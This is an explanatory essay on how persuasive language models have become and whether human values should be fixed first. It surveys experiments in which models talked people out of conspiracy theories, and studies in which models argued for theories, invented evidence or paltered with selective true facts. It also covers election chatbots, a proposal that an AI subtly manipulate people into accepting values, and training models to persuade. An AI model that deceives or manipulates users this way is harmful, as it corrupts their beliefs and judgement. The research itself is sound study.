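# How persuasive language models have become, and whether human values should be fixed before they improve further

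## The argument for fixing values before AI becomes highly persuasive

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can converse on almost any subject. Researchers have asked how far these conversations can change people's minds. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a survey of the subject, defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users. This includes changes that nobody designed the system to cause. One of the paper's examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who, after long conversations with the company's LaMDA model, became convinced that it was sentient.

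Much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns elections, fraud and propaganda. A smaller literature, mostly by people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want), is about a longer-term risk. If AI systems become able to talk people into anything, people's views about what matters may depend on which system they last spoke to. One tempting response is to settle humanity's values before that happens. This would be a value commitment, a decision that binds later people or AI systems to a set of values and is hard to reverse. It would be one route to lock-in, a state in which nobody can change values or institutions any longer, though lock-in can also happen without anyone choosing it.

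### The steps of the argument

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People's judgement about values is at present largely uncompromised: they form most of it without influence that they would reject on learning how it worked.
2. AI persuasion will soon compromise that judgement.
3. Compromised judgement cannot repair itself, because people would assess the change in their values by means of the changed values.
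4. People can fix values now, for instance by building them into the goals of AI systems or into institutions that later majorities cannot amend.
5. So people should fix them now, before persuasion gets much better.

The conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that waiting would do more harm than fixing values early. Fixing values early locks in their mistakes and gives up option value (the benefit of keeping a choice open while people can still learn more), so the conclusion holds only if waiting would be worse than both of these losses together.

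Present judgement is easy to doubt. Leaders stirred up nationalism for their own ends for centuries before AI existed. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that anyone trying to align AI has to reckon with evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that shows them to be defective. These arguments support drastic revisions to our values, and a commitment made today would preserve the unrevised ones. A defender of fixing values now can instead claim only that present judgement is much better than judgement will be once AI systems have influenced it. That claim is enough for the argument, but it makes the argument depend almost entirely on how bad AI persuasion will get.

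The claim about repair is also weaker than it looks, because it describes a complete rewriting of a person's values, which would leave them no basis for objecting. People who are only partly influenced still have friends who disagree, records of what they used to think, and other advisers. An effect that fades within weeks needs no repair unless the persuader keeps coming back.

### Moral anti-realism

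Moral anti-realism, the view that no moral facts hold independently of what people value, is often a background assumption of the argument. If moral facts exist and people can discover them, a generation that fixes its values early may prevent its descendants from making those discoveries, and a generation misled by AI may still correct its mistakes, as scientists sometimes do after a long error. Both are reasons against fixing values early, and both are much weaker if there are no such facts. Later people would have nothing to discover that present people are missing, and a manipulated population would have no independent standard to correct it. A future with different values can then look like a plain loss to people today.

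Anti-realism alone does not justify fixing values early, because it gives the values of 2026 no more authority than those of 2036. Many people also value their own capacity to reflect and change, and an anti-realist who takes people's values seriously must count that one too. People are also ignorant of ordinary facts, such as what a policy would do or which animals can suffer, and learning them changes what people want even if there are no moral facts. A moral realist can accept the whole argument, on the ground that a manipulated population would become worse at recognizing moral truth and that today's best guess is worth saving. Metaethics therefore affects how attractive early commitment looks, but the argument still depends on whether its premises about persuasion are true.

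### Where the argument comes from

In *New circumstances, new values?*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asks what happens if a pleasant ten-minute conversation can brainwash someone into perfect obedience. Common morality and the law treat such a conversation with someone who disagrees as harmless, but most people condemn brainwashing. No human can now rewrite most other people's goals in ten minutes of talk. An AI may well be able to, though nobody knows how hard it would be. Armstrong's evidence that it might be feasible is that people have fallen in love in less time. He sees a problem for AI systems that rely on people's stated or revealed preferences. Such a system will find that people approve of ten-minute conversations, but will struggle to work out how much of that approval depends on their not understanding what such a conversation could do. Armstrong does not call for anyone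 to commit to values early.

Armstrong's later work comes closer. In his Research Agenda v0.9, the subject of the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he proposed that the AI do most of the work of inferring human preferences, with people supplying the right assumptions. The AI would combine what it infers into a utility function, which ranks outcomes by assigning each one a number. The function represents one person's preferences at one moment, or over a short period around it. Because human values are changeable and open to manipulation, and a long enough interrogation can create new preferences, Armstrong counts only the answers a person would give to brief hypothetical questions. Even a person's wish to adopt whatever a convincing argument supports counts only if the argument is short and unlikely to manipulate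 them.

This would protect present values from later persuasion, as the fourth premise requires. Armstrong also expected human preferences to become stable before long anyway, and thought it better to build a stable synthesis than to let an unstable one drift. But he treated the preservation of moral growth as an unsolved problem that needed more work, and he set aside the question of how to combine different people's preferences. Without an answer to that question, humanity as a whole has no set of values to commit to. He also noted that people tend to reject values that someone hands them, and suggested that an AI might subtly manipulate a person into accepting the synthesis if it seemed safe enough, which fits poorly with the aim of protecting people from manipulation.

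A synthesis of preferences may also fail to capture what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) opposes approaches that treat human preferences as basic, including the assumption that people behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function. If that criticism is right, the procedure could fix something other than people's values. By 2022, Armstrong had moved on to the related problem of extending an AI's concepts sensibly to situations unlike those it learned from, which is the subject of the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). Any fixed set of values would need to be extended in the same way, since its makers will not have met most of the cases it has to cover.

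Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, imagined systems that take any conclusion, including a moral one, and a target audience, and return the most convincing arguments for it. People could then no longer join a discussion "without risking their object-level values being hijacked", meaning their values about particular things, not their views on how to arrive at values. Dai rejects the defence of cutting off all outside contact, including with other people who might pass on an AI's arguments, as highly damaging to a person's moral development. Dai adds that people who are sure of a few simple values can tell their AI to block every message that might change them, while people who are still uncertain would lose too much by doing so. Dai has hoped instead that people can understand philosophical reflection well enough to continue it safely with AI, which is close to the opposite of fixing values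 early.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, quoted Dai's scenario at the start of an essay on persuasion tools but took a milder view of the danger. He expected the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, leaving public reasoning somewhat worse, and gave a 5% chance that the problem matters more than AI alignment as usually understood. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes feared that people would use persuasive AI to lock themselves and their children into their present ideology, and that even careful attempts to make AI truthful might lock in existing biases.

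None of these four recommends that humanity bind itself soon because of AI persuasion. They describe a danger, and only Armstrong proposes a method someone could use to do so. A reader replying to a series of essays on value change endorsed permanent values more plainly, arguing that people's deepest values are by definition those they do not want to change, so the task is to work out what they are and then keep them. That position does not depend on persuasion. The full argument combines ideas from writers who mostly did not draw its conclusion, which is no reason to think it wrong, but it means that nobody's authority supports it.

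### What counts as compromised judgement

Values are malleable, as Ammann argued in *Premise one* (2023), so a change in values does not by itself show that something has gone wrong. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract with the same premises, adds that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor hinder legitimate ones. Legitimacy here depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new values are good.

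Ammann's series illustrates the distinction with three people who come to love jazz. One man is bored by it at first but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he hears what his friend hears. He could have stopped at any time. A woman acquires the same taste by joining a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques on its members. The two cases differ in how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. The third person comes to love jazz because a recommendation algorithm kept serving videos about it. The series places this case between the other two because nobody forced the viewer, but the algorithm served the company's interests and may have worn down the viewer's ability to stop and think. Conversation with a persuasive AI will often resemble the recommendation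 case more than the cult.

In the first premise, uncompromised judgement means judgement formed without influence that the person would reject if they learned how it worked. The jazz listener would not mind learning how he came by his taste, whereas the cult member, one hopes, would reject the cult's methods. But a thorough enough persuader could defeat this test by also changing what its target is willing to reject, so that the target would approve of everything. The test should therefore rely on the judgement of the person as they were before the influence, or of someone like them whom it has not reached.

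So a large change of mind does not by itself show that someone has been compromised. If an AI persuaded them to drop a false belief by showing them accurate evidence, they would probably be glad to learn how it happened. They would object if they learned that the AI had invented evidence to make them drop a true belief.

Another gap is that experiments usually measure attitudes, while the argument is about values. An attitude is agreement with a particular claim or policy, usually measured on a scale from 0 to 100. A value is a general, lasting standard that a person uses to judge many questions. Someone may come to support a higher fuel tax because they learned something about fuel taxes, without changing any of their values. In Minds Almost Meeting's podcast conversation *Can We Change Values?*, the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a value as a collection of dispositions, only one of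 which is the belief that the thing is valuable. She thinks square dancing is valuable and is glad it exists, but she has no wish to do it, so she does not value it in the full sense. By that standard, a survey answer captures at most one part of a value.

Authors define "opinion" and "attitude" differently. *Artificial Influence* follows the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, who in 1953 called a person's usual answer to a specific question an "opinion" and kept "attitude" for an inclination to approach or avoid something. In most survey experiments, "attitude" now means what Hovland's group called an "opinion". The group also warned that people can seem persuaded without any lasting change in what they do.

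### An early forecast

Barnes's essay is useful because she said what she would count as success before capable systems existed. It gives reasons to expect persuasive AI within five to ten years. The essay mentions events of September 2021, so the five-year mark falls around the end of 2026. She offered three definitions of success.

In a scenario of *highly competent persuasion*, a person from a present-day industrial society talks to a charismatic AI avatar for as long as they like. They know beforehand that it may lie or try to manipulate them, and that it can fake realistic images and video. There is about a 50% chance that they come away trusting it more than other sources of information and would choose to get their information from it for the next few days.

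With a *companion bot*, a person has unlimited access to an AI persona made for them. After some months, there is again about a 50% chance that they have an emotional bond with it and want to continue. It affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and whoever controls the bot controls the opinions.

*Assistant bot.* A person finds an AI assistant so reliable on matters they can check that they are just as likely to ask its advice on matters they can't, and they expect it to know better than their friends. They let it filter much of what they read and come to depend on the product.

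Barnes put the chance of highly competent persuasion at 15%, and of each bot at 30%, figures she called "very made-up". Each is the chance that the technology becomes possible at least a year before AI systems capable of long-range strategic planning, given roughly $100 million of effort on top of general progress in machine learning. The figures do not measure whether anyone would build it. Because of the one-year condition, a low figure can mean either that persuasion is hard or that planning will arrive too soon afterwards for persuasion to matter separately.

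She thinks highly persuasive AI is feasible partly because persuasion suits machine learning, since results come back quickly. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys five million hours of paid conversation, or 30 million ten-minute chats, each ending with the person reporting what they now think. A persuader also doesn't need to convince anyone permanently. If it wins people's trust and they return before the effect wears off, even a fading influence could have the result she fears.

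On the other side, humans evolved among other humans who were trying to manipulate them, so easy ways to manipulate people should be rare. Political canvassing in the United States had shown small effects if any, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Barnes suspected, however, that earlier persuaders were limited mainly by how little time they had with each person, whereas a companion or assistant would have plenty. She also thought that opinions reported right after a conversation make a poor training signal, since people do not always believe what they say and may later change their minds. Follow-up surveys are better at showing whether an opinion lasts than whether it is sincere.

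### How experiments measure persuasion

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments with the same basic design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each participant either to talk with an AI that argues for the statement or to join a control group, which might chat with the same AI about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

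The random draw matters because people who choose to debate an AI differ from those who don't. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else. Any later difference between them must then come from the conversation or from chance, and researchers can estimate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce. The control group shows how much ratings would have changed anyway, for example because people answer a repeated question a little differently. The rating beforehand lets researchers adjust for where each person started, which makes the estimate more precise.

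The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' mean attitudes afterwards. If both groups start at 40, and the persuaded group ends at 49 while the control group ends at 41, the effect is 8 percentage points (pp), where one point is one unit on the 0–100 scale. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's answers differ. With an SD of 32 points, an effect of 8 pp is 0.25 SD.

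The eight points are the average shift across participants, not the percentage who changed sides. Everyone may have moved by eight points, or a fifth may have moved by forty while the rest did not move.

A single experiment measures how persuasive one system is at one time. To find out whether the period of uncompromised judgement is ending, researchers need to repeat the measurement on successive models. They also need to measure whether the effect lasts, how deeply it changes people's views, and how people feel about it once they know how it worked. The table lists what to look for under each answer.

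| Measurement | Ending fast | Ending slowly | Not ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of each new generation of models, same design | Rises steeply, with no sign of levelling off | Rises by a point or two, or by less each time | Stays flat, or no higher than human persuaders achieve |
| Follow-up after weeks or months | Most of the effect remains, or grows with repeated contact | Part of it remains | Little or nothing remains |
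| What changes | General values and conduct, across many questions | Many separate attitudes, and now and then a value | Only the attitude under discussion |
| Reaction on learning how it worked | People object, but their views stay changed | People object and partly change back | People endorse the change, or drop it at once |

The rows can give different results. A model could move attitudes by twenty points using accurate facts that people are glad to have, which would be fast progress in persuasion but no threat to judgement. A weaker model that people consult every day for years could do more harm, even if a ten-minute test found almost no effect. Whether progress is too fast also depends on how long people need to decide. If a careful decision about humanity's values would take thirty years, persuasion that becomes overwhelming in twenty has come too soon, even if it improves gradually.

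## Single conversations that change conspiracy beliefs and voting preferences

Psychologists have often used belief in conspiracy theories as the standard example of resistance to evidence. On one influential account, people hold these beliefs to meet a need, such as for certainty or a sense of control, so facts should do little to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the counterevidence was too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people may believe the same one for different reasons, but a language model can respond to whatever reasons each person gives.

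### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people whose rating was above 50. They then gave the model each person's rating and reasons and instructed it to persuade the person that the theory was wrong. The three rounds of messages took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked with the same model about an unrelated topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

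Belief fell more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group, by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. In both experiments, those who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial belief, and a follow-up to the first found that the loss remained two months later. Most of them still leaned towards the theory, however. In the first experiment, 27% ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was about 11 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election, and about 6 points among people who said their theory was extremely important to their view of the world.

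These figures come from the paper as first published in *Science*, which later issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis had not applied the screening rules as the paper described them, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data for the two experiments. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the average fall in belief is still about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The exact numbers for subgroups are less trustworthy than the main result.

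The effect also spread a little to other conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, the model discussed only one theory with each participant, but participants' average belief in 15 well-known theories fell by about three points after the conversation. Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* summarises a later experiment with 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered that belief, and participants who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably. This shift in how they viewed Jews is closer to a change in values than a revised opinion about one alleged plot would be, though it was still measured by a survey question.

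The model persuaded people with almost entirely accurate evidence. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Old conspiracy theories are easier to rebut because other people have already written the rebuttals. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when little was known about it. Among 789 people with conspiratorial views of the event, a conversation with the chatbot about it reduced belief by 0.38 SD compared with reading a fact sheet or talking about something else. The researchers had set the chatbot to ask people about their reasoning and to say when there was too little information to draw a conclusion, according to New Atlas'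 *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.

### Talking people into one

In all of these experiments the model argued for the better-supported side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the opposite case in four studies with 3,996 Americans. They recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and rated it between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned the model to argue against the theory ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). In every study except the third, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for either side. The studies had no control group because people in earlier control groups had hardly changed their beliefs.

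The first study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards. The second used the standard model, and the third used the standard model with instructions to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four leading models of early 2026 with the original instructions. The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and the share of the model's checkable claims supporting the theory that were judged false by an automated fact-checker.

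| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

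The rise and the fall in belief did not differ significantly in size with either version of GPT-4o. Standard GPT-4o tried to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations, so its safeguards made almost no difference. The newer models changed people's beliefs more, but they also wrote about twice as much per conversation as standard GPT-4o.

Unlike the other three models in the last study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually resisted instructions to promote a theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief among the people it was supposed to convince fell by 14 points.

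Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds and left the fall almost unchanged. One reason is that the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. In many of these, it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But the instruction also made the model less persuasive when it did argue for the theory, with 64% of the effect that standard GPT-4o had without the instruction. The researchers did not separately preregister this third study and call its results exploratory.

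Accurate claims could still mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as it did overall. When the model was instructed to be accurate, the most accurate quarter of conversations still raised belief by about 5 points. The paper calls this *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A model can select suggestive facts and omit the context that explains them, and a fact-checker checking each claim separately will find little to object to.

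Participants did not seem to notice that they were getting worse information. In the first study, those who heard the case for the theory rated the arguments as stronger than did those who heard the case against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). They also said they had learned more new information, and their trust in AI rose more. Both groups thought the model was about equally unbiased. This may be partly because people find it more pleasant to talk to a model that supports a suspicion they half hold than to one that disputes it.

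Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth study, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, that share rose by less than 9 points with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, and neither rise was statistically clear. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to suspect in private.

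Every participant who had heard the case for a theory then received a correction. They read a notice that the AI might have used false information, then talked with a second AI that had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. On average, the correction more than undid the effect. Belief dropped by 19.2 points in the first study, ending 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, ending 3.2 points below. People who had heard only the case against the theory ended lower still, about 12 or 13 points below where they started. The false case may have had a lasting effect, or the correction may have been less effective because it targeted particular claims rather than the theory as a whole.

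The researchers deliberately excluded firm sceptics and firm believers, so these studies don't show whether a model can persuade someone who thinks a theory absurd to believe it. A person who moves from 50 to 64 has become more suspicious but is not a convert. The effects also look very large in SDs, because people who all start between 25 and 75 differ little from one another. The 13.6-point rise in the first study is 1.19 SD, but the same rise would be far fewer SDs on a question where people's answers spread across the whole scale.

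### Changing how people would vote

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to real elections. In the American experiment, as outlined in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election, asked how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and randomly matched each of them with a chatbot that supported one of the two. The chatbot was instructed to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the person's views. Participants knew it would try to persuade them.

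Two months before the election, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, as Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger shift is roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people). In both countries the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Chatbots that supported a person's own candidate had much less effect.

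Americans may have moved less because they already knew so much about Trump and Harris. A side experiment in Massachusetts, where the chatbots discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, is consistent with this explanation. Most people have probably heard far less campaigning on that subject, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports a double-digit effect. But the American, Canadian and Polish contests differed in many ways, and the researchers could not randomly assign people to countries.

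A shift in ratings matters politically only if it changes votes. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told AFP, in a report that Vanguard carried, that about one in 10 participants in Canada and Poland and about one in 25 in the United States switched the party or candidate they said they would vote for. He added that people don't always vote as they say they will. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist who did not take part in the research, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the chatbot "doesn't change your view of your own candidate." She thinks the American result is mostly a change in how warmly people feel about the other side's candidate.

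The researchers classified the chatbots' messages by 27 rhetorical strategies to find out which ones worked. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of a shift. Emotional appeals, direct calls to vote and attempts to answer objections in advance were rarer and worked less well. Conversations about policy moved people more than conversations about a candidate's personality. These comparisons can mislead, because the chatbots may have used more facts with people who were easier to persuade. But when the researchers prevented the model from using facts, it became far less persuasive, which is better evidence that the facts caused the effect.

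Most of the claims were accurate. In all three countries, however, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, although all of them had instructions to stick to facts. The researchers found this with an AI fact-checker, which they had compared with professional fact-checkers, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people reached the same result. Rand's explanation is that the models reproduce patterns in their training data, and that right-leaning content online tends to be less accurate.

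### Whether being moved by evidence compromises judgement

Several findings suggest that people who became less convinced of conspiracy theories were responding to good evidence, so their change of mind need not show compromised judgement. *Just the facts* (2025), a follow-up to the first conspiracy experiments by the same researchers, varied the model's instructions to test what the effect depended on. The effect disappeared only when the model was told to persuade people without counterevidence. People who scored higher on open-minded thinking changed their beliefs more, and those who felt persuaded mostly credited the model's rational, evidence-based approach. In a related experiment, described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, beliefs fell whether or not participants recognised the persuader as an AI, so awe of the machine cannot be the main cause. On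 this reading, the 2024 results are good news about human judgement, since people with an entrenched false belief turned out to be open to correction.

The evidence a chatbot presents may not explain all of its effect. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* reports that people also became less convinced of conspiracy theories after a chatbot prompted them to reflect on their uncertainties. That method would easily pass the test of uncompromised judgement, since few people would object to having been asked to reflect. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues pooled their four studies, people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. Part of the effect may therefore be deference to a source that seems knowledgeable, which is often sensible, but only if the source is reliable. It is less clear how much tailoring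 adds. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial American political issues.

The experiments in the opposite direction make the optimistic reading much harder to accept. People who heard fabricated evidence were also responding to what looked like evidence, and they moved about as far. They could not check claims during the conversation, and their sense of how strong the arguments were misled them. Careful reasoning does not help people much when someone else has chosen or invented the facts they reason from. It could even make things worse if open-minded people also respond more to false evidence, although the finding about open-mindedness comes only from conversations that argued against conspiracy theories.

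So it matters where the evidence came from, and the definition of uncompromised judgement can account for that because it depends on how people react when they learn how they were influenced. When participants learned that an AI had probably invented evidence for a conspiracy theory, their belief in it fell, on average, to slightly below where it had started. But they also had a second persuasive conversation, so learning about the invented evidence may not explain the whole drop. Invented evidence is also an easy case. Most people would probably not object if a declared advocate used accurate evidence, since they know that an advocate leaves things out and that they should hear the other side.

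Accurate but selective evidence from a source people think is neutral is much harder to classify. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, notes that the ideal in which the better argument wins works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A person who gets most of their information from one assistant may never learn what it left out, and so may never be able to object. By the definition, their judgement is still compromised if they would have objected had they known. Surveys of how far their views moved, or of whether they found the arguments convincing, cannot detect this.

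This weakens the second premise as people usually state it. The size of the effect shows how much a system can influence people, but whether that influence compromises them depends on what its operator tells it to do, what its developer allows and what else its users read. Standard GPT-4o moved people towards or away from the truth depending on its instructions, and GPT-5.2 mostly refused to move them away from it. Rand also notes that a chatbot can persuade only people who choose to talk to it. However, the election experiments show that a system can use inaccurate claims to persuade people even when its operator isn't dishonest.

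The results are also a problem for anyone who wants to commit soon. If a conversation with fabricated evidence is enough to compromise judgement, systems that can do this already exist, and the people who would choose humanity's permanent values may have been talking to them. In these studies, a few minutes of correction undid the damage, but after a value commitment the same correction would come too late. A defender of early commitment can reasonably reply that few people have yet had such a conversation and that waiting will expose more of them. But this reply relies on a forecast of how people will use AI, which no experiment with a single conversation can supply.

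The corrections worked by rebutting false statements of fact. A persuader might change what someone cares about without making any false statements, and a correcting conversation would then have nothing to rebut. But if people are persuaded mostly by factual claims, values that depend little on facts may also be harder to shift. Beliefs about assassinations and preferences between candidates both depend heavily on facts, so these experiments provide little evidence about how easily a system could shift such values.

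## How persuasiveness changes with model size, training and generation

To measure how quickly AI persuasion is improving, researchers have to give many models the same task with similar participants. Effects from separate studies are rarely comparable, because the topic, country or rating scale can affect the results more than the model does.

### Larger models and single messages

Developers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models at writing static messages, which the reader cannot answer. Twenty-two were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading commercial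 models of early 2024. The developers of these two had not published the models' sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. Larger guesses gave similar results. The researchers gave all the open-weight models the same extra training in following instructions, so that differences in this training could not explain the results.

Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy questions, including assisted suicide, foreign aid and the electoral college. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults read one of these 720 messages, a message by a human writer, or nothing, and then rated their agreement with the policy. A message from a model of average size (37.9 billion parameters) raised agreement by 5.8 points.

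The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so multiplying the size by a given factor adds the same number of points whatever the starting size:

gain in points = 1.26 × ln(new size ÷ old size)

The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so a tenfold increase in size adds about 2.9 points. Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points. Returns diminish, because each further point takes more extra parameters than the one before. Going from 700 million parameters to 7 billion adds as many points as going from 70 billion to 700 billion, although the first step takes 6.3 billion extra parameters and the second takes 630 billion. But if developers multiply the size of their models by the same factor every year, the effect rises by the same number of points every year.

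Persuasiveness may grow even more slowly than this. The study first circulated as *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), but in the published version the researchers also tried other curves. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which eventually levels off. It implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion only 1.25 points more. A power law fitted less well and implied gains of perhaps 5 points. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and most of the curves fitted the existing models about equally well, differing mainly in their predictions for models that nobody had tested.

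To find out why larger models were more persuasive, the researchers checked whether each message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the intended side. Once they adjusted for these three checks, model size no longer made a clear difference. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 on the checks had no estimated persuasive effect. The two commercial models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve on these checks. Message length, readability and the use of moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, which has only 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than either commercial model, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

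The explanation is plausible but not proven, because the researchers could not randomly assign coherence to models, and another ability that improves alongside it may be the cause. If the curve mostly reflects small models learning to write a coherent paragraph, it is a poor basis for predicting what a model that already writes well could learn next. A 200-word text also leaves little room for abilities that matter in conversation, such as answering an objection.

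### Conversations and computing power

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested conversations on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in three experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants had to stay for only two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

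Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a message it wrote, a difference of 2.9 points. For GPT-4.5, a later and larger OpenAI model, the advantage was 52%, or 3.6 points. These figures imply an effect of roughly 7 points for a message and 10 for a conversation. Part of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but their study was much smaller and could more easily have missed a three-point difference. Nine minutes of conversation contain far more argument than 200 words, so the advantage may come partly from the amount of argument rather than the interaction.

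*Levers* measured scale by compute, the number of calculations used in a model's initial training on text. Across all the models, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points to the effect of a conversation, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 1.07 and 2.13. This estimate is not directly comparable with the 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in parameters, because compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

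This average combines two groups of models with different results. The researchers gave one group of open-weight models identical post-training, the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from raw text. In that group, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points. Among models post-trained by their developers, the estimate was 0.32 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 1.9. Scale may still help these models, because their developers used different, undisclosed training methods, which could hide a gain. But among frontier models, the larger one was often not the more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3, although outside estimates suggest that both used much more compute than GPT-4o.

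### What post-training and instructions add

The clearest evidence that post-training matters comes from two versions of GPT-4o, one from August 2024 and one from March 2025. Both probably had the same initial training. In a direct comparison, the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same gain from scale. OpenAI has not said what it changed, so nobody outside the company can tell which part of the new training was responsible, or whether OpenAI intended the result.

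Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade, in two ways. One method trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a reward model, a second model trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's view. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that the reward model rated highest.

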